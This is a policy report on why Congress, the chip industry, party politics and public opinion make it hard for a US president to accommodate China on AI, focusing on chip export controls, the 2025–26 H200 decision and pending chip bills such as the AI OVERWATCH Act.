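# Domestic political obstacles to accommodating China on AI in Washington

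## What accommodation would ask of Washington, and who decides

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems, and since 2022 Washington has tried, with some wavering, to keep China's behind. It relies mainly on export controls, which ban the export of certain goods or require a government licence for it. The most important of these goods are the advanced chips that train and run AI models. Some American strategists think trying to keep China behind is a mistake. They doubt that a decisive lead would last, or they fear what a nuclear-armed rival might do if it expected one, and they would accept a rivalry with limits and regular contact. Their opponents answer that the lead is real, that chips sustain it, and that China would take any concession and give nothing in return. A president who sided with the first group would also face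 domestic obstacles, because Congress, the chip industry, the AI companies and the other party's candidates could all make such a policy politically harder to pursue.

### The terms

Accommodation means accepting some of a rival's interests or strength to lower the risk and cost of the rivalry. In this report, primacy is the aim of staying decisively ahead of every rival in advanced AI. A China hawk is a politician or adviser who favours pressure on China over concessions to it.

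Managed competition is continued rivalry within agreed or tacit limits, maintained through regular talks. Its best-known statement is *Competition Without Catastrophe*, by two former Obama administration officials, which called competition with China "a condition to be managed rather than a problem to be solved" (Campbell and Sullivan 2019). They thought engagement had failed because Americans expected it to change China, and that the new enthusiasts for competition were making the same mistake by expecting pressure to change it. They wanted a steady state in which the two countries coexist as major powers, on terms that favour American interests. They were willing to give up military primacy in the Indo-Pacific, which they judged difficult to restore and unnecessary for deterrence. They also wanted crisis channels, and agreements at least as detailed as the 1972 rules for encounters between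 American and Soviet ships at sea. They were much less willing to compromise on technology, where they wanted Washington to protect its advantages with some tighter restrictions on trade and investment, chosen selectively and in consultation with industry and other governments.

Campbell and Sullivan also rejected what they called an accommodative "grand bargain", in which the United States would concede China a sphere of influence in Asia. They thought this concession unacceptable and expected Beijing to break the deal once its power had grown. Neither man would therefore have liked the label of accommodation, but it still fits in the broad sense, because they accept China as a lasting major power and accept limits to avoid war. Their version is mild, however, and excludes parity in AI.

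Advocates of restraint, a school of strategy, want the United States to pursue narrower aims abroad than primacy. They have mostly written about troops and alliances. Erica Lonergan of Columbia University and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, extend restraint to AI in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*. They argue that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure, that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, and that a gap between the two countries matters only if it grows large enough to undermine American security. They still want the United States to strive for global leadership in AI, through investment at home and lighter regulation of technology firms. Support for restraint therefore does not necessarily bring support for AI safety regulation.

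### Four separate requests

A restraint programme for AI might include regular talks, shared guardrails, US acceptance of rough parity and looser US chip controls. These measures have different drawbacks and opponents, though people often argue about them as if they were a single proposal.

Talks would require the least of Washington, since neither side would have to give up chips or models. In *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, MacCarthy proposes that the two countries begin by exchanging information about AI risks and ways to reduce them, without expecting an agreement at first. Campbell and Sullivan, who wanted more contact with Beijing, warned that if Washington seems too eager to cooperate, Beijing can use cooperation as a bargaining chip. They would lead with competition, follow with offers to cooperate, and refuse to make concessions elsewhere in exchange for Chinese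 help on global problems.

Guardrails are limits or safety measures on building and using AI, which the two governments could agree on or adopt in parallel. Each government would give up some freedom of action and have to trust, or check, that the other had done the same. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power. If they are right about that, a limit that only one side keeps could be worse than no limit. Campbell and Sullivan were wary of a grand bargain because they doubted that China would keep its word once it no longer suited China to do so, and the same doubt applies to guardrails.

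Accepting rough parity is harder to picture because it mostly means not acting. Washington would stop treating a Chinese model nearly as good as the best American one as a failure that demands a response. Lonergan and Jensen can accept that, since they expect several centres of power in the coming decades whatever the United States does. Hawks question why the United States would willingly accept parity. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, reports that Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, considers the shortage of advanced chips the central bottleneck keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI. Chinese engineers have said something similar. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and named the lack of computing power as the main constraint.

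Looser chip controls attract support for largely unrelated reasons. Lonergan and Jensen favour less punitive economic tools because coercion can provoke retaliation. China controls 98 percent of the world's supply of gallium, processes 90 percent of its rare earths, and has already imposed and then withdrawn controls on critical minerals during a trade dispute with Washington. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, made a commercial case, arguing that Chinese AI systems should run on American chips, which would keep leverage in Washington, and that strict controls leave the Chinese market to domestic chipmakers such as Huawei.

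The commercial case is a plan for winning the rivalry, and it does not require making the rivalry safer or calmer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues export licences, loosened the controls in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule's stated grounds include the need to maintain American "technological superiority", a goal that a believer in primacy could endorse.

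Many people who want safety talks with China oppose selling it AI chips. The Biden administration, with Sullivan as national security adviser, imposed the first broad controls on AI chips and later sent officials to Geneva to discuss AI risks with Chinese officials, and it saw no contradiction between the two. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, compared chip exports to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". As Khawam points out, AI developers also compete with the Chinese firms that would use those chips, so safety may not be their only motive. Whatever the motive, a vote against chip sales is poor evidence of how a member of Congress would vote on a safety agreement, and lobbying by chipmakers for sales does nothing to advance guardrails.

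### Chip policy from 2022 to 2026

BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them in later rounds. Nvidia, the leading American designer of such chips, responded by building the H20 to fall just under the thresholds. The Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed it in July. Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy the chip. Khawam suspects Beijing wanted to protect its own chipmakers and hold out for something better.

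On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the far more powerful H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X. He wrote in a post that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America," according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

The rule that carried this out took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS now reviews licence applications to export the H200 to China case by case, where it previously presumed denial. Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips still face that presumption. An exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers will face no delay, that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States, and that the buyer screens its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test at least a sample of every shipment.

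That test allows the Treasury to collect its money. The chips are made in Taiwan, and a presidential proclamation of 14 January put a 25 percent tariff on certain imported semiconductors. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff on certain advanced semiconductor articles*, from the law firm White & Case, describes these as a narrow set of imports not intended for use in the United States. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an H200 bound for China would presumably owe the tariff when it enters the United States for testing. Routing the chips through the United States probably has something to do with the Constitution's ban on taxing exports. Critics have still questioned the tariff's legality.

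Other critics objected to the safeguards. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, pointed out that a buyer can redirect chips once they are in China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations concluded that no policy could permit such exports and still protect national security. He would ban all AI chip exports to China.

Washington's approval did not ensure that chips reached China. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales picked up later. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in a single quarter, but had stopped shipping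 them by mid-November, although the permission was still in force.

### Who can do what

A president can open talks with Beijing without anyone's approval, as Trump did on AI in 2026. To make a more binding international commitment, he can sign an executive agreement, which does not need the Senate's consent. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, which looks unlikely for any bargain with China.

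He also controls chip exports, through BIS. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the bureau list goods, require licences for them and refuse those licences. It can change its policy in a final rule without inviting public comment, which is why the H200 rule could take effect on the day it was published. A successor could reverse the rule just as fast. Officials exercise much of this discretion outside published rules. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, describes Kessler pressing staff to speed up approvals.

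The executive holds all of these powers by delegation from Congress. Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the authority to regulate foreign commerce, and Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, counts four comprehensive statutes since 1949 in which Congress delegated part of that authority. ECRA passed as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill to which members often attach other measures. The chip bills of 2025 and 2026 would take back some of this power, as Congress has done before. In the NDAA for fiscal year 1999, Congress reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles and moved their licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department because it was concerned about technology reaching China.

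Blocking a single decision is much harder, because a president can veto the attempt. Since the 1970s the law has let Congress stop a major arms sale by joint resolution. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions but, by Khawam's account, have never blocked a sale with one. A custom that does not exist for chips has worked better. When a senior member of the relevant committee objects early to an arms sale, the State Department generally holds it back while the two sides negotiate.

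Congress can also limit accommodation through its control of spending. Since 2011, a rider on NASA's budget has barred the agency from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without special authorisation. A president would probably dispute a similar rider on AI diplomacy, but the agencies that would do the technical work on guardrails depend on congressional appropriations.

ECRA also gives Congress an unusually strong power to investigate. The Commerce Department must hand over licensing information if the chair or senior minority member of the appropriate committee asks for it. Two Democrats, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, used this right within weeks of the H200 announcement, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025). In November 2026 a Republican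 chairman, Brian Mast, went further and published licence information. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information* (2026) reports requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000, some of them for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Mast opposes the sales and chose what to stress, but he could release the figures without a floor vote or the Senate's agreement.

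### Two tables at once

A standard way to analyze a leader in this position is the two-level game that Putnam (1988) described in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*. The negotiator bargains with foreign counterparts and also with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home, and a move that makes sense in one negotiation may be ruinous in the other. Any deal has to survive what Putnam called ratification, meaning every process, formal or informal, needed to endorse it or carry it out. The negotiator's win-set is the set of deals that would survive, and agreement is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap. A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can plead that people at home would never accept more. During the Panama Canal talks, for example, the American secretary of state kept reminding the Panamanians that he needed 67 senators. But a small win-set also raises the risk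 of what Putnam called involuntary defection, when a leader makes a promise in good faith and then cannot deliver.

Most of the ratification of an AI deal would be informal. Putnam's example of how that can go wrong is the American attempt to trade arms for hostages with Iran. Both governments seem to have wanted the deal, but it collapsed as soon as it became public, without a vote. Chinese negotiators watched Washington ban the H20 and allow it again within about three months, so they have reason to wonder how long any American promise on chips would hold.

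Putnam also studied a successful case, the Bonn summit of 1978, where the United States, West Germany and Japan each promised economic measures that were unpopular at home and then carried out almost all of them. He concluded that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted, for domestic reasons, what the other governments were demanding. An American president seeking accommodation on AI would need a similar minority, but the people in Washington who most want to sell chips are mostly not the ones who want guardrails.

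## How wide and how deep the agreement on China is

Few members of Congress argue openly for accommodating China. Members of both parties describe China as the United States' most serious rival, and they write hundreds of bills on that basis. Few of those bills become law, and Trump's decision to allow advanced chip sales to China has divided Republicans.

### Many bills, few laws

The Asia Group, a consultancy that Kurt Campbell co-founded and chairs, called bipartisan interest in China "wide but not deep". For 2024, its *The 119th Congress and China* lists nearly 40 congressional hearings on China, down from 50 in 2023, and more than 800 bills, resolutions and amendments. Only one significant measure became law, an act, passed almost unanimously, that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, and Trump then suspended it.

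Congress was busier in 2025. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* counts 56 hearings, with 36 in the House, 19 in the Senate and one joint. Six dealt only with AI. In the first half of the year, 38 percent of senators and 19 percent of representatives were lead sponsors of at least one China bill. Republicans introduced most of these bills, with 103 to the Democrats' 22 in the House and 85 to 24 in the Senate.

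Republicans were the lead sponsors of four in five China bills, so the consensus is lopsided. But the count covers only lead sponsors and misses Democrats who sign on to a Republican's bill. It also combines bills with different purposes. Senate Republicans wrote mostly about national security and Senate Democrats about human rights. House Republicans favoured human rights and democracy, while House Democrats often wrote about trade. A bill condemning repression in Xinjiang, for example, adds to the total but doesn't limit what a president can offer Beijing on AI.

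A few sizeable measures passed in 2025, all inside larger bills. A budget act will end the duty exemption for foreign parcels worth less than $800. After four years of debate, limits on American investment in China passed as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The NDAA also included a weakened BIOSECURE Act, which keeps federal money from certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers. Negotiators dropped a chip export bill from the NDAA after the White House and House leaders opposed it.

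Most bills on any subject die, so the small number of China bills enacted doesn't show that members are insincere. The chip bill is better evidence that the agreement is shallow. Congress restricted investment and biotechnology but gave way to the president on chips, where he had a commercial policy to defend.

### Why members take hard positions

Many members of Congress think the threat from China is serious. For *The Role of Congress in U.S.-China Relations*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Chivvis and Miller (2023) analysed bills and speeches and talked to congressional staff from both parties. They found surprising agreement about the danger, with members citing China's military build-up, acquisition of foreign technology, protectionism and territorial encroachments. Marco Rubio, then a senator, called China "the most formidable near-peer adversary our nation has ever faced". Chivvis and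 Miller's method favours members who speak often, as they acknowledge, so doubts may be more common than their account implies.

The hawks' military argument is that advanced technology sold to China will end up strengthening its armed forces. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, objected to the H200 decision mainly because the chips could help China's military build AI. Republican Senators Tom Cotton, Pete Ricketts and Mike Rounds argue that the United States needs more aggressive controls to keep its technological lead. Mike Gallagher, Moolenaar's predecessor, argued more broadly for deterrence, saying that to avoid war, a country must show that it is "both capable and willing to wage war".

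Rubio warned of a "vast espionage campaign against American universities and industry and research centers". Smuggling is a related worry, and the proposed Chip Security Act would make exporters add security checks and report signs of diversion.

Concern about human rights brings Democrats who might otherwise be wary of confrontation into the agreement on China. Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator, said China's assault on freedom was nowhere "more comprehensive and more atrocious than against the Uyghur Muslims in Xinjiang". Gallagher linked human rights to technology when he warned of a world living under the Chinese Communist Party's "tech-powered dystopia". Someone who believes that will see a Chinese AI system as good as America's as both a commercial setback and a tool of repression that Beijing could use at home and export.

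The Select Committee keeps these arguments in front of Congress. The House created it in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65. All the opponents were Democrats, who feared it would be partisan, but 146 Democrats voted for it. The committee cannot take up legislation as a standing committee does, but it investigates, recommends and publicises, and its staff can draft bills for members to introduce. That alone raises the number of China bills. The House and Senate versions of the next NDAA included many of the ten military recommendations the committee made in 2023.

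In 2025 the committee published 12 investigative letters and sent 31 more urging companies, most often technology companies, to take particular actions. By then its two leaders were acting together less. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then its senior Democrat, both criticised the H200 decision, but in separate statements. The Asia Group observes that Moolenaar avoided backing letters in which Krishnamoorthi pressed the administration on China, while Krishnamoorthi avoided stressing Republican campaigns against Chinese batteries and electric vehicles.

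Electoral incentives push in the same direction, though perhaps less strongly than people in Washington assume. A congressional staffer told Chivvis and Miller that toughness on China had become a proxy for how members see America's role in the world. Moderates worried about looking weak or un-American, and some hesitated to challenge one of the last points of agreement between the parties. Yet The Asia Group expected China to be only a "tertiary" issue in the 2026 midterm elections. No member of the Select Committee was defending a toss-up House seat, and only two representatives from toss-up districts had been lead sponsors of China legislation in 2025.

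Toughness on China seems to lose members of Congress few votes, rather than win them many. If it won many, members at risk of losing their seats would presumably have shown more of it. Trade is an exception, since Iowa's soybean farmers suffered when China stopped buying in retaliation for Trump's tariffs. A vote against chip exports hurts no comparable group in most districts.

### The record up to 2023

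Chivvis and Miller thought Congress had mostly responded well to a real problem. It had expanded the government's power to screen foreign investment and banned imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2023, it authorised $11.5 billion for a programme to deter China in the Pacific, although the Pentagon had asked for only $6.1 billion. Worry about China also helped Democrats pass an industrial policy that many of them wanted anyway, the $280 billion CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises semiconductor production in the United States.

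The two researchers feared that Congress would go too far, making it harder to live with China while protecting American interests and avoiding war. Taiwan was their clearest case. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taipei against the White House's wishes, and China answered with a burst of military operations around the island. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then took up a bill to upgrade relations with Taiwan and impose automatic sanctions on China if it attacked.

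Several senators objected to the bill. Mitt Romney, a Republican, called it "highly provocative and bellicose". Brian Schatz, a Democrat, wondered whether its symbolic provisions would gain the United States anything or only speed up China's preparations for war. The committee approved it by 17 votes to 5, but Congress enacted a revised version, and the annual spending bill left out that version's $2 billion in grants for Taiwan. The senators' caution shows that members who agree about the threat can disagree about how much risk to take in meeting it. However, Chivvis and Miller found very few members of Congress who would argue for diplomacy as a policy.

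### Where the agreement breaks down

Members of Congress disagree about what competition with China should achieve. Cotton wants "total American victory" and sees economic separation as a way to slow China's growth, as well as to protect American jobs and keep technology from the Chinese army. Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district is in Silicon Valley, wants a "constructive rebalancing" of trade, which he thinks would also lower the risk of conflict. Khanna could conceivably accept rough parity in AI, which Cotton could not do without giving up his aim. But Khanna has been willing to suspend China's normal trade status if China does not change its industrial practices, so a belief in coexistence doesn't reliably lead to gentler policies.

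The argument over how to preserve the American lead is mostly among Republicans. Cotton, Ricketts and Rounds would deny China chips, while Sacks wanted to sell them to China. Steve Daines, a Republican senator from Montana, has generally supported Trump's commercial approach to Beijing.

Trump's chip sales made China policy a test of loyalty to him. The three hawkish senators had tried to head off the decision and criticised it when it came. All three were up for re-election in 2026, but their seats were relatively safe, which must have helped. House leaders sided with the White House against the chip bill in the NDAA. For Republicans in competitive districts, being close to Trump helped in a primary but could hurt in November. The Asia Group expected Republicans to follow the president's position on China more closely as the election approached, and Democrats to have more freedom.

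Many Democrats used that freedom to attack the president as too soft on China. Krishnamoorthi called the H200 decision a strategic error that conceded critical capabilities to China. In opposition, even Democrats whose voters favour cooperation with Beijing can gain by accusing a Republican president of giving too much away.

### The public is cooler about confrontation

Most Americans dislike China, but fewer do than a few years ago. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,507 adults in March 2026, 27 percent had a favourable opinion of China, up from 14 percent in 2023, and 71 percent had an unfavourable one (Silver and Clancy 2026, *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*). In Pew's newest survey on China, from September 2026, just before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, 1,168 adults rated the country on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Feelings had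 warmed since 2021 but remained cold overall (Clancy 2026, *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years*).

Republicans and Democrats have moved apart on China as average favourability towards it has risen. In 2023 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that majorities of Republicans, independents and Democrats considered China's rise a critical threat, for the first time since 2002. By 2025 the Council had concluded that the public's bipartisan support for competition "no longer holds". In Pew's March 2026 survey, 34 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans viewed China favourably.

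Republicans also differ by age. In January 2026, Pew asked 8,512 adults whether China was an enemy, a competitor or a partner. Among Republicans aged 50 and over, 55 percent chose enemy, compared with 32 percent of those under 50. Among all adults, 60 percent chose competitor, 28 percent enemy and about 10 percent partner.

In the Chicago Council's July 2026 survey, 57 percent of respondents wanted "friendly cooperation and engagement" with China and 40 percent wanted to limit the growth of its power (Kafura 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*). Liberal and moderate Democrats both favoured cooperation, but Republicans were split. Among those who identify with Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement, about three fifths of the party, 63 percent preferred limiting China's power, while 57 percent of other Republicans preferred cooperation.

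These answers depend heavily on the choices people are given. In 2024 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked people to make the same choice between cooperating with China and limiting it. Republicans chose limits by 67 percent to 28, while Democrats split almost evenly. When the Council added the option of doing each where appropriate, 55 percent chose it, including majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents. The 57 percent who chose cooperation in 2026 therefore probably include many people who would also like some pressure. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, found in 2026 that 69 percent wanted Washington to work with China where the two countries' interests align. That position is easy to agree with, and it leaves open whether those interests align on AI.

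The labels a survey offers also affect how people describe China. In Pew's January survey, about one in ten people called China a partner. A month later, AP-NORC (2026) asked 544 adults to place China on a scale from close allies to enemies, and 23 percent chose one of the two friendly categories. Another 44 percent chose "not friendly but not enemies", which fits managed competition fairly well.

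Republicans support accepting parity with China much less than the public supports contact or cooperation with it. According to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*, a survey for the Brookings Institution and the Chicago Council in September and October 2026 found that people of all political leanings considered avoiding war with China a very important goal, but Republicans were uncomfortable with Chinese power equalling or surpassing America's. Democrats were divided over accepting China as an equal global power, though most thought cooperation on problems such as arms control was very important.

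### Racing, chips and an AI agreement

In polls, large majorities favour caution on AI. In a Fox News poll of registered voters reported in December 2025, eight in ten favoured a careful approach to managing AI's risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, found that nearly three quarters of adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development.

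Careful development is easy to endorse, so polls are more useful when they ask voters what they would give up for it. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked voters to choose between stricter AI rules and competitiveness with China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most chose the rules even if this meant potentially ceding the lead, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. An earlier poll by America's New Majority Project found that the prospect of Chinese leadership in AI softened support for limits on American development, but not enough to give rapid development a majority.

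Many Americans may also doubt that the United States leads China in AI. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June 2026 which country was more advanced in AI, only 17 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats named the United States, and in both parties more people named China. Hawks can use that belief to argue for a greater effort, and advocates of accommodation can use it to argue that China has already caught up.

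The chip bills are popular too. AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reports that 60 to 66 percent of likely voters support each of three bills that would tighten chip security or export controls, and that opposition to each is no higher than 15 percent. Support ranged from 68 to 77 percent among Republicans and from 57 to 63 percent among Democrats. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and its wording gave respondents little reason to object. The questionnaire (AI Policy Institute 2026) described one of the bills, the MATCH Act, as making companies in allied countries follow the rules that American firms already follow on selling chipmaking equipment to China. It did not mention lost sales, Chinese retaliation or friction with the allies, but 23 percent were still unsure.

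An AI agreement with China had as much support among Republicans as the most popular of these bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) described an AI agreement to 750 Republican voters in May and asked whether they would support "President Trump negotiating this kind of agreement with China". Forty-seven percent said they would strongly support it and 30 percent somewhat, while 9 percent were opposed. The group advocates AI safeguards, and the question named a president whom most of these voters like. Support would very likely have been lower, perhaps much lower, if the question had named a Democratic president.

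Voters can consistently support both chip controls and an AI agreement, since the Biden administration pursued controls and talks together. But they may not hold either view firmly. In an NPR, Chicago Council and Ipsos survey of 1,025 adults, reported by Michigan Public (2026), only 42 percent followed news about relations with China even somewhat closely, compared with 70 percent for the economy. *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) found that 40 percent did not know enough about AI to weigh its risks against its benefits. Opinions held this loosely give a president room to act, but they would do little to protect an unpopular deal once opponents began to explain its drawbacks.

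### Does opinion follow the president?

If the consensus on China were hostile enough to rule out accommodation, Trump's summits and chip sales should have brought him a heavy political penalty. If it were instead shallow and followed the president, his supporters should have warmed to China as he did.

The political penalty for accommodating China has been modest. Silver and Clancy found that Republican confidence in Trump's decisions on China fell by 7 points, to 71 percent, between August 2025 and March 2026. The fall may have little to do with China, because Americans rated his handling of several other countries about the same. Republican hawks in Congress held hearings, wrote bills and complained, but the administration kept licensing chips.

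The public has not simply followed Trump either. Pew found that in the year to March 2026 favourable views of China rose by 8 points among Democrats, only 11 percent of whom trusted Trump on the subject, and by 2 points among Republicans. Kafura describes the wider public's shift towards cooperation as matching Trump's own direction, but most MAGA Republicans still want to limit China's power. The best evidence that Republicans followed Trump is that the share who call China an enemy fell from 59 percent in spring 2024 to 45 percent a year later, after he had returned to office. But it was still 44 percent in January 2026, after he had met Xi and approved sales of the H200 chip to China, so his turn to dealmaking apparently changed few minds.

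Republican politicians have followed Trump more closely than Republican voters have. House Republican leaders helped him stop a chip restriction that was consistent with the party's record on China, and most Republicans deferred to the White House when talking about Beijing. Hawks such as Cotton kept their views but lost the argument for now. Republican politicians defer to Trump personally and would not defer to a Democratic successor, who would face the same Republican voters and Republican representatives free to oppose any concession.

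## What the chip bills would take out of the president's hands

A law on chip exports would bind Trump and his successors, whatever their party. By 4 December 2026, Congress was close to passing one. Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to attach them, according to the same report. Negotiators had not yet published the combined text. The fullest published versions date from April to June, and lawmakers have since changed at least the length of one ban and the rules on servicing chipmaking machines.

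A president can tighten chip controls without a new law. In November 2026 the Commerce Department used an interim final rule to close a loophole in them, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026). The bills matter mainly because they would make the controls harder to loosen, but none of them would stop a president from talking to Beijing about AI.

| Bill | Vote | Main duty or power | Room left to the president | What it would obstruct |
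|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 42–2, one present | BIS must refuse licences for the strongest chips and notify Congress before licensing others | No waiver in the June text; the December version bans Blackwell sales for at least 18 months | Looser controls, acceptance of rough parity |
| Chip Security Act | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 42–0 | Commerce must require checks on where exported chips are | Waiver after 30 days' notice to Congress | Very little; it adds a condition to sales |
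| MATCH Act | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 36–8 | Allies get 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment | Washington may still permit servicing | Looser controls, acceptance of rough parity |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House | BIS could require licences for renting chips over the internet | BIS decides whether to use the power | Looser controls, if BIS uses it |
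| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Passed the Senate unanimously | BIS must investigate credible reports of smuggling | BIS judges which reports are credible | Quiet tolerance of smuggling |

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast introduced this bill in December 2025, the month Trump announced the H200 sales, and his committee approved it on 21 January 2026. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* reports that Rich McCormick and Andy Barr cast the only votes against it and Darrell Issa voted present. All three are Republicans. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Jim Banks introduced in April, began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, including Tom Cotton and Elizabeth Warren. In June, Mast offered nearly identical text for the House defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

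Mast's text sorts data-centre chips mostly by total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. A chip is "covered" if it scores 4,800 or more. A lower-scoring chip is also covered if it packs its performance into a small area or has memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. A chip is "restricted" if it scores 21,000 or more. The H200 is covered and Nvidia's top Blackwell chips are restricted. The H20 probably falls below the processing thresholds, in Khawam's reading, but it may still be covered because of its memory bandwidth.

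BIS could still license covered chips for China after notifying Congress, but it would have to refuse every licence for restricted chips, whether the buyer was in China or had its headquarters or ultimate parent company there. The same rules would apply to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The text has no waiver, even for emergencies, although the law on arms sales has one. Khawam finds the omission defensible because he sees no plausible emergency that would require selling advanced AI chips to an adversary.

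Mast's text would also restrict any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that meets the processing thresholds for covered chips, even if it is weaker than the H200. The provision is meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under a limit, as it did with the H20. It would also prevent a negotiator from offering China a new mid-range chip as a modest concession. He could offer only older models, which are worth less to China each year.

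Axios describes the committee's version of the Blackwell ban as lasting two years, but Mast's June text has no expiry date. The two years apparently refer to a lock on the thresholds, which BIS could not change until 24 months after the Commerce Department had sent Congress a required AI strategy. Even then, the ban would continue unless BIS changed the thresholds, which would require it to find no harm to national security, consult Congress for 30 days, update the strategy and win a majority vote among the agencies that oversee export policy.

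The December version would bar Blackwell sales for at least 18 months. If that period runs from a signature in December 2026, it will end in June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office. The 24-month lock would have lasted until his final weeks at the earliest.

Mast's text would also undo decisions already made. It would terminate existing licences for covered chips, including the unused parts of the approvals that Mast published in November. BIS would then have to reject every new application within one business day, until 14 days after Congress received the "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could shorten the freeze by writing it quickly or prolong the freeze by not writing it. The strategy would have to assess whether China would make fewer chips of its own if it could buy American ones, which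 is the claim behind Sacks's case for selling.

Supporters present all this as help for Trump. In his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks says the bill codifies the president's own restrictions. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, adds that American firms should not have to wait behind customers in hostile countries for scarce chips. The bill would also free approved American cloud companies from some licensing when they install chips in friendly countries, provided they keep most of their computing power in the United States. Sacks was not persuaded. Khawam recounts that he replied "Correct" to a social media post calling the bill an assault on presidential authority.

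### Licensing an H200 sale, step by step

Suppose Mast's June text has become law and a president has promised Beijing 200,000 H200s for Alibaba in exchange for a guardrail, perhaps a duty on both governments to report serious AI accidents to each other. Khawam calculates that the January rule's cap on shipments would let China buy nearly 900,000 such chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The promised sale would therefore equal a little under half of China's expected output that year.

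The president must first end the freeze, which requires Commerce to send Congress its plan for winning the AI race and then wait 14 days. Publishing that plan during talks on limiting the race would be awkward, but the requirement does not prevent the sale.

Nvidia then applies for a licence, and BIS works with the other agencies that review exports to prepare a file. The file contains the application and the proposed licence, with the number of chips, the buyer and the conditions. BIS must certify that it has enforceable ways of ensuring that Alibaba has not supported, and will not support, China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. It must also certify that the sale will not harm the American defence industry, the supply of chips to American customers, America's lead over China in installed processing power, or national security in general. The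 director of national intelligence can add a different assessment.

Alibaba is a difficult buyer to certify because it is on the Pentagon's list, and BIS would have to state that the government has no information indicating that the company supports the Chinese military. Choosing another customer would not help the president with the certification about processing power, because any large sale narrows the American lead at least a little. A president who accepted rough parity as a goal would have to certify that his own concession did not bring parity closer.

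Officials might sign the certifications anyway, arguing that the United States would remain far ahead. Courts would probably not stop them, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review. The risk would be political, since the certifications and supporting analysis would go to committees whose members might want to prove them wrong.

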